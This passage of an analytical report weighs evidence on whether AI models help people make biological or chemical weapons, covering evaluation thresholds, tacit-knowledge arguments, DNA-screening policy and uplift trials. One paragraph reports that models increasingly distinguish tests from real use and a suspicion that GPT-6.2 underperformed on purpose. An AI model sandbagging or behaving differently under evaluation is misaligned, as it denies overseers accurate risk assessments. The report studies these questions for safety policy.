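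Vague thresholds are a separate problem. Anthropic's definitions depend on phrases such as "significantly help" and "functionally substitute", which careful people could apply differently to the same results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher score would have changed the answer. He said the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", though he thought the decisions were mostly good. Turner quotes a similar admission from OpenAI that it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift in a new test of simulated laboratory work.

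The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a novel-weapon threshold updated since the previous report, so verdicts on older and newer models are harder to compare.

A fixed pass mark would be clearer, but not necessarily better. Anthropic's tests include multiple-choice questions, design problems and expert ratings of written plans, and no formula converts the results into the chance that someone could make a weapon. A developer could also train a model to score just below a published limit. Companies could reasonably compromise by saying before testing which combination of results would change their decision. Outsiders could then at least check whether each company followed its own rule.

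The tests might also miss a sudden rise in ability. Mowshowitz expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' usual failures, and he doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect this in advance. Each new model does slightly better than the last, so no single release seems alarming enough to prompt a warning.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Scores on OpenAI's High-level biology tests fell slightly with GPT-6.2, and Mowshowitz worried that the model might have underperformed on purpose, though he had no direct evidence. He doubted that the model deserved the Critical rating, but was not confident.

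Testers may also give a model too little time or computing power. In one biological design test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 two hours and compared it with human specialists who had two to three hours. When the company gave the model 24 hours and reports from earlier attempts, it improved on most measures. The outside reviewers raised the same concern about Mythos 5.1. A determined team would have weeks and could keep trying until something worked.

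These are reasons to treat a negative verdict as provisional. They do not show that the models can already supply the missing expertise, and SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 count against a hidden jump in capability, at least in that model.

### Novices or trained people

Karnofsky's argument is mainly about people who lack expertise, and so were the early company policies. Untrained people far outnumber trained ones, and most terrorists are untrained. If AI could make even a small fraction of them competent weapon-makers, the number of possible attackers would rise sharply.

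Others worry more about people who already have some training, partly because they get more out of the same model. In its chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model provided more capability to users with more expertise. Scientifically trained fellows at the company who tried similar work with Mythos 5.1 needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers, and they could also recognise some of the model's mistakes.

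This advantage grows over a long project. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a weapon takes ten steps and AI raises the chance of completing each one by ten percentage points.

| | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 50% | 0.1% |
| Novice with AI | 60% | 0.6% |
| Trained team without AI | 80% | 11% |
| Trained team with AI | 90% | 35% |

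AI raises the team's chance of success by 24 percentage points and the novice's by only half a point. Uplift measured as a ratio is larger for the novice, whose chance rises about sixfold while the team's rises about threefold. AI would add more successful attacks through novices than through trained teams only if more than 48 novices attempted the project for every team. There might well be that many, since trained people who want to commit mass murder are extremely rare, but nobody knows how many people of each kind would try.

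Recent evidence gives some support to those who worry about trained users. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. After testing another set of OpenAI models, SecureBio concluded that their potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, a trained scientist also carried out the deadliest biological attack in the recent record.

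However, few terrorist groups are funded teams of experts. Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State had money and some specialists, but most groups have neither, and many of the teams that could benefit most work for governments. Anthropic says that an actor such as a determined state has a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. The novel-weapon threshold therefore partly measures what AI might do for state weapons programmes. The more relevant cases for terrorism are probably graduate students, laboratory technicians and disaffected scientists, who already have some of the skills and might use a model to fill in the rest.

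## The case that missing information is not the main barrier

The argument that AI can supply missing expertise assumes that expertise can be put into words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks only part of it can be. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she writes that since the 1980s people have expected each new biological technology to put weapons within reach of the untrained, and that AI is only the latest. In her view, they keep overrating information and underrating hands-on skill, teamwork and organisation.

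### What instructions leave out

A laboratory protocol records only part of what its writers knew. A scientist may do something that makes an experiment work without being aware of it, and a colleague can pick up the habit only by working alongside them for a long time. Delicate procedures also depend on muscle memory and sense memory, according to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*.

Other knowledge is spread across a team. A restaurant kitchen can serve sixty dinners in an evening even though no single cook could explain how all the work fits together, and a new crew with the same recipes would struggle at first. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls this communal knowledge and says it tends to disappear when a team breaks up.

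Instructions also need adapting to each new laboratory, because water, equipment and staff differ. She argues that beginners, unlike experts, cannot work out the changes by experiment, and that even faultless advice would not give them the skill to carry it out.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defines tacit knowledge more broadly than AI developers do in their tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice exam on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with questions meant to be obscure to anyone who had not done the work. Every model tested scored above 63 percent, the 80th percentile among experts with PhDs, but below the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition, anything that fits into a multiple-choice question is already explicit knowledge. The exam shows that models can answer questions about many practical techniques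 that textbooks omit, but it cannot show whether someone reading the answers could perform those techniques.

### Evidence from the state programmes

Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and a smallpox weapon, then sent samples of the organisms and extensive protocols to other facilities for production. Staff there were trained professionals with government funding, but they could not make either weapon until the original designers came to help. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, producing the anthrax weapon took five years. Visiting scientists filled the gaps in knowledge, but adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments, and the result still differed from the original.

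*Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's extracts from her 2014 book, gives her figures for what biological programmes spent and produced.

| Programme | Duration | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | about 60 years | $35 billion | Several working weapons, but engineered organisms stayed at the exploratory stage |
| United States | 27 years | about $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs |
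| Iraq | 20 years | over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations only |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | about $10 million | No working weapon |

She attributes much of this to the organisms. Living things change and react to how people handle them, so they are less predictable than fissile material. Skill with one organism does not necessarily carry over to another, so a group that fails with one cannot simply switch. Even the two largest programmes suffered repeated contamination and delays.

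Secrecy makes tacit skills harder to learn. People learn these skills by talking, watching one another and comparing mistakes, but a secret programme has to limit who knows what. If a terrorist cell keeps its members apart to protect itself, they can't teach one another.

The history of state weapons programmes is better evidence that terrorists would struggle to build a large arsenal than that they would fail to carry out a single attack. Governments wanted weapons that soldiers could store, transport and use reliably, and a terrorist might settle for much less. The Soviet programme also eventually produced weapons. Part of the history comes from interviews that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley held between 2008 and 2012 with former weapons scientists, who may have been inclined to stress how indispensable their skills were. These programmes also worked with older tools, and the reader who compiled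 the extracts from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book recommends it but rejects its optimism that progress in biotechnology will leave the barriers mostly in place.

Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, who belongs to the same school of thought, accepts in *AI and bio-threat assessments* that AI could become a concern for biological weapons development but writes that the possibility "remains distant". She also warns intelligence analysts against relying on AI to judge foreign programmes, because it works with data that people can quantify or codify and so misses the tacit knowledge involved in weapons work. An analyst who counts equipment and publications could also miss this knowledge without using AI.

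### Barriers that advice does not remove

Even a group with the right skills needs materials, somewhere to work and enough time before the police notice. It then has to turn an agent into a weapon and deliver it. Most studies of AI look at the early, informational part of this process, but *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) calls for analysis of the whole chain, from the first intention to the release. It cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Although that is a tiny share of humanity, it would still be a concern if even a few of them wanted to kill.

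Some of these barriers reinforce one another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that the prospect of an inspection or a police visit led programmes in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Japan to stop work, move equipment or destroy material. Interruptions are especially damaging in biology because organisms are sensitive to changes in their surroundings. She therefore wants inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, even if they never catch anyone. The 1975 treaty bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance.

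Lack of motivation is also a barrier. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) calculates total expected harm by multiplying the expected harm of an attempt by the number of attempts, so the total is zero if nobody tries. AI advice could encourage attempts by making projects look feasible, including ones that will fail. A group that spends a year on a failed CBRN project may do less harm than one that buys rifles.

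### Controls on materials and DNA

Governments maintain several of these barriers by law. Under export controls, a company needs a licence to sell listed equipment, chemicals or organisms abroad, and officials can refuse if they distrust the buyer. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials from non-state actors, but some countries still have few or no export controls. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that controls help even when they do not block every purchase. A secret programme has to buy from scattered sources, the parts may not work together, and the extra experiments needed to fix this reveal gaps in its staff's knowledge.

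The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors, the chemicals used to make them, into three lists according to the danger they pose and how much industry needs them. Member states must declare plants that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals and must admit inspectors. European Union rules also hinder bomb-makers by limiting public sales of explosives precursors and requiring sellers to report suspicious purchases.

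In DNA-order screening, a company that makes DNA to a customer's specification checks whether the order matches genetic material from dangerous organisms or toxins, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Chan and colleagues call this the natural place for a safeguard because it is where a computer design becomes a physical molecule, but they warn that AI-assisted design is making screening harder.

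In the United States, screening of synthetic DNA orders began as a voluntary industry practice. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy with verification and penalties, which replaces a 2024 framework and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, explains the rules. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will set the standards and test whether screening works. Violators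 can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years.

The policy binds only people and institutions that take federal research money. Suppliers may screen everyone else's orders too, but no federal law requires it. A future president could also revise the policy, and the testing depends on available funds. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, have bipartisan support. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them, early in the Congress that meets in January 2027, into a law that covers every supplier.

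Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel efforts under way, according to Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. She expects American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wants more than 80 percent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

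Unlike tacit knowledge, these barriers depend on political choices. A government can strengthen them if AI weakens others, but it can also neglect them.

### Six steps

People who accept all of this can still disagree about AI, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a plot has six independent steps, each with a 40 percent chance of success. The chance of completing all six is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4 percent. If AI raises the chance of success to 80 percent for two of the steps, the overall chance becomes 0.4⁴ × 0.8², or about 1.6 percent. These figures, like the others below, are invented.

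A sceptic can say that the plot still fails more than 98 times in 100. Even if AI made the two steps it helped with certain to succeed, the other four would keep the overall chance of success to only 2.6 percent. Someone choosing a weapon would have little reason to prefer this one.

Someone worried about AI can say that the danger has quadrupled. With 100 such attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 34 to 81 percent, and a single success would be catastrophic if it caused a pandemic. With only four attempts, the number of serious biological efforts that Leitenberg counted, the chance rises from 1.6 to 6.4 percent. Who is right therefore depends largely on how many people will try and how much harm a success would do, and no test of an AI model can measure either.

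The calculation also allows only one try at each step. In practice a group may be able to repeat a failed step, but doing so takes more money and time and gives the police more chances to detect the group.

| Assumption | Without AI | With AI on two steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try at each step | 0.4% | 1.6% | 4 times |
| Up to three tries at each step | 23% | 37% | 1.6 times |
| Up to three tries, with a 10% risk of arrest before each retry | 15% | 27% | 1.8 times |

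Retries make the plot far more likely to succeed with or without AI. They shrink AI's effect as a ratio but enlarge it in absolute terms, from about 1 percentage point to 14 in the second row. Willingness to retry then matters more than AI, at least for a group that can tell which step went wrong. Many beginners cannot, but an adviser that diagnoses failures might make a second try useful for them. An attack is harder to repeat than a laboratory experiment because a failed one may alert the police.

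This calculation, like the one based on Mueller's 20 tasks, also treats the steps as independent, which they rarely are. Suppose half of all groups have an 80 percent chance at every step and the other half have no chance at any step. The average at each step is still 40 percent, but the average chance of completing all six is 13 percent, over thirty times the original figure. If AI then made two steps certain for everyone, the average would rise to 20 percent, entirely because of the competent groups, since the others would still fail at the remaining four steps. Multiplying average chances can therefore make a weapon look much harder than it is for the few groups most likely to succeed.

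### An early sceptical review

Peppin and colleagues published their review in December 2024, when the best-known tests of AI and biological weapons had used GPT-4 and models of similar age. They examined whether chatbots would give attackers information and plans, and whether specialised biological AI tools would help them design harmful organisms or toxins. They concluded that the evidence did not show that either was an immediate danger.

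One review found four studies of chatbots. The first, from 2023, was the most alarming, but it involved only about a dozen students and had no comparison group using the internet alone. RAND's test with 45 participants and OpenAI's with 100 both included such a group and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give full details. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies.

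A small study can miss a real effect, so the review had better support for its claim that nobody had demonstrated a danger than for its suggestion that there was none yet. Several of its authors worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in lighter regulation, though others came from universities and research institutes. The review also said that dismissing the possibility of future harm would be irresponsible.

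Later work has treated their claims unevenly.

| Claim in December 2024 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Chatbots add little to what the internet offers | Weakened for work on a computer |
| Information alone does not get a novice through laboratory work | Mostly supported by a 2026 trial with mid-2025 models |
| Biological AI tools are too limited to pose much risk | Weakened, though no published study has reached a new human pathogen |
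| Tests should cover the whole chain | Still largely undone |

Recent evidence has weakened the first claim the most. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI often reached expert level on computer-based biology problems. Bengio and colleagues also cite a test by Anthropic in which models without safeguards helped with planning tasks substantially more than the internet alone did.

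The claim about physical work has held up better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest trial of novices in a real laboratory, found no significant gain from LLM assistance in completing its main tasks. The models it tested are now more than a year old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Biological design has changed the most since the review. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have used AI to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of these genomes worked. They also report that Claude has designed new proteins that worked in experiments. However, they know of no published study in which anyone used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked.

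### Replies to the tacit-knowledge argument

Critics reply that AI can now teach some of what once required a mentor. Bengio and colleagues note that models can give tailored advice in real time by video and audio, and that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology protocols. Video can show a model mistakes that the user does not know how to describe, which answers part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection. An interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, goes further, with a section headed "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier".

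That heading overstates the evidence. In the 2026 laboratory trial, novices with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual AI model. Its researchers suggest that a demonstration may convey skills such as sterile technique better than text. This finding counts against the usefulness of 2025 chatbots, but it also suggests that people can learn some tacit skills from a screen, without years of working with a mentor. An AI that watches and demonstrates might eventually do better than either YouTube or those chatbots.

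Another reply is that fewer people will need the skill themselves. Contract laboratories do experiments for paying customers, and robots can carry out some procedures from written instructions. RAND researchers quoted in Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* accept that some people lack access to suitable laboratories but say such barriers "are falling apart". The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* says the risks from AI might not be transformative, but that AI could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

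Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that machines rarely automate a whole task and that someone has to notice and correct their errors. New tools also create problems that take new expertise to solve, according to George Mason University's summary (2024) of an interview with her. Outsourcing brings in another company, whose staff can ask questions and keep records, but the protection this gives the public depends on whether they do. Automation may therefore shift part of the barrier from the attacker's skill to the supplier's checks.

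AI might also help with planning and teamwork, which sceptics consider the hardest parts of weapons work. One model can draw on many disciplines, so a small group might need fewer specialists and have less trouble coordinating them. Help with every step compounds, as it did with Mueller's 20 tasks. In the six-step example, raising the chance of success at every step from 40 to 60 percent gives an overall chance of 4.7 percent, nearly three times the result of doubling the chance at two steps.

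Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI-assisted planning will probably increase both the number of attacks attempted and their chance of success, though physical obstacles limit their severity. They are less confident that AI will help groups coordinate, because they know of no case where it has enabled cooperation that wasn't feasible before. The best-documented way they describe for dangerous skills to spread is still from person to person. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, and Ukrainian investigators later looked into reports that cartel members had joined the country's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. Those reports came after most of the growth, so they cannot explain it, but they suggest that some criminals still think training from experienced people is worth traveling to a war zone.

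## Trials of AI help with planning and biology problems

Most studies of uplift take place on paper or at a computer, and participants' written answers are scored by experts or against an answer key. Nobody handles a dangerous organism, so these studies are far cheaper and safer than laboratory trials, but they cannot show whether anyone could carry out the work.

### Two trials in January 2024

RAND's study was a red-team exercise, in which volunteers play the attacker. Twelve teams of three planned a large biological attack, with each person spending up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. Three extra teams with different backgrounds brought the total to 45 people. Experts then scored how feasible each plan was. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model did slightly worse and teams with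 the other slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. All the plans had serious flaws.

RAND could have detected only a very large effect with so few teams. A simple test that ranks the plans would have shown a statistically significant difference only if all four teams using a model had outscored all four internet-only teams. The teams with models used the public versions, which often refused to help.

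OpenAI's trial the same month was larger and avoided much of the refusal problem by using a research version of GPT-4. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some biology. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use the model. Graders marked their answers to tasks covering several stages of making a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these gains was statistically significant.

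OpenAI's result is compatible with a modest benefit. If individual scores typically varied by about two points, a trial with 25 people in each group would reliably detect only gains of about 1.6 points or more. The larger gain among experts may have been due to chance, but it fits later evidence that trained people benefit more from using a model.

### Anthropic's trials in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic asked contractors to spend up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten people and that Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group.

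That effect was much larger than RAND or OpenAI had found, but the trial was very small. In a group of nine, one person who scores 50 points higher than expected raises the average by more than five points. A ratio also depends heavily on how low the control group scores. Since nobody can score above 100 percent, a 2.53-fold gain means the internet-only group averaged less than 40 percent.

In a harder trial in November 2025, people with doctoral-level training wrote step-by-step laboratory protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders checked them for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make the procedure fail. Participants with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet, according to Anthropic's *System card* for the model. The ratio had been 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Protocols written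 with Opus 4.5 still contained an average of 5.8 critical failures.

Some of the improvement in raw scores came from extra time. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, twice as long as those in the Opus 4 trial. The published ratios imply that the internet-only average rose from about 27 to 34 percent between the two trials, even though that group used no AI. Anthropic therefore compared the AI users in each trial with the internet-only group from the same trial.

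### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

Several of these studies use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed to measure how well someone can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. For each question, test-takers see text and an image and decide which of several statements are true. In the hardest version, which Anthropic uses, they get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones.

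This scoring explains why virologists average only 22 percent. If a question has six statements and someone judges each correctly 78 percent of the time, the chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 22 percent. By the same arithmetic, a score of 57 percent requires about 91 percent accuracy on each statement. An expert with a low score may therefore still know the subject well.

Anthropic points out that the experts answered questions in their own specialties, so unfamiliarity with the field does not explain the models' lead. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. In a laboratory they could look at the experiment again, run a check or ask a colleague.

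Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43 percent on the VCT in 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 57 percent in the spring of 2026. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent in September on a slightly updated version, so scores have barely risen since the spring.

### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of problems

The largest published study of novices on computer-based tasks appeared in February 2026. A team led by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and Christina Knight, then both at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, worked with SecureBio and others on *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. ("In silico" means done on a computer.)

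Two groups of people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments took part. The first was ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. Over two months they worked through written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Because each person worked under both conditions, differences in ability partly cancel out. The other 47 people had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding or design task, either with AI or without it.

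The eight sets of problems ranged from general biology questions to virology troubleshooting and computational design, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4, so they could check one model's answer against another's. Participants in earlier trials with a single model could not do this.

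Novices with AI did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy was about 5 percent in the control group and just over 17 percent with AI, or about three and a half times as high. The confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of roughly 12 to 27 percent. This is a large gain, but novices with AI still got most of these difficult problems wrong.

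On the VCT, novices scored 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it, while experts scored 22 percent. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10 percent without AI and 41 percent with it, while experts scored 31 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the fourth, molecular biology, experts scored 33 percent and novices with AI scored 25 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts worked without AI and under the short time limit.

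AI made no clear difference on a long virology task, where novices scored 58 percent without it and 53 percent with it. The researchers think they removed much of AI's advantage by giving everyone the scientific paper that described the method, so the control group did not have to find it. If so, AI helps on other tasks partly by finding the right source, and a person with a good library or a knowledgeable friend might not need that help. Participants also accidentally missed part of the instructions for this task, so the result is weak evidence.

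Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology set, the models alone scored 49 percent, nearly twice the score of assisted novices. More than 80 percent of participants tried to verify the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. A novice who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, however, assisted novices scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21 percent.

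People in both groups were overconfident. When participants with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for the control group. Such overconfidence would be a serious handicap for someone planning a long project.

The study also reports that 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The figure comes from what participants wrote about their work, and some of the problems were general biology questions that safeguards would be unlikely to block, so it does not mean that nine in ten dangerous requests succeeded.

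Other limits could have biased the results in either direction. Some participants had experience testing language models, which ordinary novices lack. A few found questions from the public sets online. The researchers logged AI use on their own platform but could not rule out its use elsewhere, which would have made the measured gain too small. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice sets, so their many answers are not equivalent to answers from many people.

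### Trained biologists with Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave the virus-protocol task to people with doctorates in biology but no background in weapons or biodefence. Twelve used Claude Mythos Preview without its safeguards, ten used Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. They had 16 working hours over three days. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group and averaged 4.3 critical failures. The best protocol still had two, and nobody produced a complete one.

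The table shows results from successive trials of this task. The last column is an illustration that assumes the 18 checks are independent and equally hard, which they surely are not.

| Model that participants used | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Implied chance of a protocol with none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 9.6 | 1 in 850,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 1 in 76,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 1 in 1,100 |
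| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 1 in 140 |

As the average number of failures falls steadily, the chance of a flawless protocol can stay close to zero for a long time and then rise quickly. On the same assumptions, that chance would reach 15 percent at an average of 1.8 failures and 50 percent at about 0.7. The trend is not smooth, since participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5. However, the Opus 4.6 group had one day less, and with about ten people per group, some of the difference is probably random.

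In November 2025, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important signal of rising capability. For the Mythos Preview trial, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 because the virus already had a published protocol. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but did not meet the new one. The stricter threshold is defensible, since a protocol with four critical failures would not work.

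Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures over five attempts, slightly fewer than the PhD biologists who used it. The biologists' help did not measurably improve the model's work on this task, but five attempts are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

In a separate trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial, but all ten participants had the model, so the trial can show how good the assisted plans were but not how much the model improved them.

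### Expert ratings

Anthropic also asks specialists to work through attack scenarios with a model and rate its help. More than a dozen did so with Mythos Preview, using this scale:

| Rating | What the model's help is worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search |
| 1 | A junior specialist with a year or two in the field |
| 2 | Saves an expert real time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields |
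| 3 | A consultation with a knowledgeable specialist |
| 4 | Rare insight that few experts could offer |

The median rating was 2. Two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Several specialists found that the model helped most with the subjects they knew least about. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. The same problem affects any study that asks users how much a model helped them.

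Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 the same median rating of 2 in September 2026, according to the *System card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Reviewers who had also tested Mythos 5 in June rated the newer model as no better, and in some cases worse. Two of the three chemists gave favourable ratings, and the third gave a 0. If both favourable ratings were 3s, the chemists' median rating was 3 but their average was 2.

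These ratings are informed opinions about conversations that the experts themselves steered. The experts judged the resulting scenarios largely feasible, but an expert who guides a model towards a workable plan supplies some of the expertise, and a novice might never reach that plan. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the outside assessment that criticised Anthropic's small panel, also warns that slow studies based on expert judgment may be out of date before they are finished if models improve quickly enough.

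### Generalists against specialists

In a further exercise, Anthropic and its partner Frontier Design Group tested whether AI lets a general biologist match a specialist. They chose a defensive problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease, so that no one would have to design a weapon. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models and had 16 hours to write a research plan, which independent experts then graded.

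In June, with Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic considered this its strongest sign that a model might replace scarce experts. But if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

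The order reversed in September with Mythos 5.1, when two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams. But the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. The specialists noticed technical trade-offs that the model had missed. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

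Together, the two rounds suggest that specialists have at most a small advantage when everyone has AI. They do not show how much AI reduced the specialists' advantage, because no team worked without it. Writing a plan to protect a crop also differs from developing a weapon in secret, even if the underlying biology is similar.

Teams planning an attack did less well. In June, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, reported moderate to high uplift from Mythos 5, but experts who examined the plans closely found critical gaps in every one. In a separate exercise, seven chemists with the model outperformed three with only the internet. Their plans looked plausible on paper but left practical problems unsolved, and a control group of three gives only a rough idea of how much the model helped.

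### Errors that users carry forward

In the September tests, users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while those who did not tended to carry them into their plans. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Even the plans of Anthropic's scientifically trained fellows were rated only marginally feasible.

This is consistent with the finding that novices did better when they deferred to the models, because the tasks were different. On a single hard question, the model is right more often than the novice, so copying its answer raises the average score. A long plan may contain dozens of the model's answers, and a novice who accepts all of them also accepts the wrong ones, which can ruin the project.

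Later models have not solved the problem. Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, differed from it only modestly and did not improve on several of its main weaknesses, according to its *System card*. In November, a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 included tasks about viruses that infect bacteria and about rare-earth elements. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic reports that in 27 of 32 responses, participants called the task impossible within 16 hours without the model. Yet experts have so far given no report from any model more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

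### Why the results rose between 2024 and 2026

Better models explain part of the change. The best evidence is Anthropic's virus-protocol trials, in which average critical failures fell by more than half on much the same task. Participants also had more working time, which makes the comparison less clear, but extra time for participants cannot explain the models' improvement on the VCT.

Removing refusals also helped, though probably less than it might appear from comparing RAND's results with Anthropic's. RAND's teams struggled with models that would not answer, while Anthropic tested versions built to comply. But OpenAI's participants in 2024 showed no significant gain with a research version that refused less, and the 57 novices gained a great deal using models with their normal safeguards.

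The tasks also changed, which may matter as much as the change in models. RAND asked for a complete attack plan, whereas the novice study mostly used questions with a known right answer. Anthropic also asked for complete attack plans in 2026, with far stronger models, and graders still found critical gaps in every plan. AI's measured benefit is largest on well-defined problems and much less clear on open-ended plans. OpenAI's gain of less than one point in 2024 is therefore not directly comparable with the fourfold gain in 2026.

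The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. This is a sensible way to assess how far AI as a whole has changed what people can do, but it exaggerates what a new model adds for someone who could use last year's model instead.

### Why a high score does not mean a plan would work

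A protocol can earn most of the available marks and still contain an error that is enough on its own to make the experiment fail. One that earns two-thirds of the marks could have several such errors, as the Opus 4.5 trial showed.

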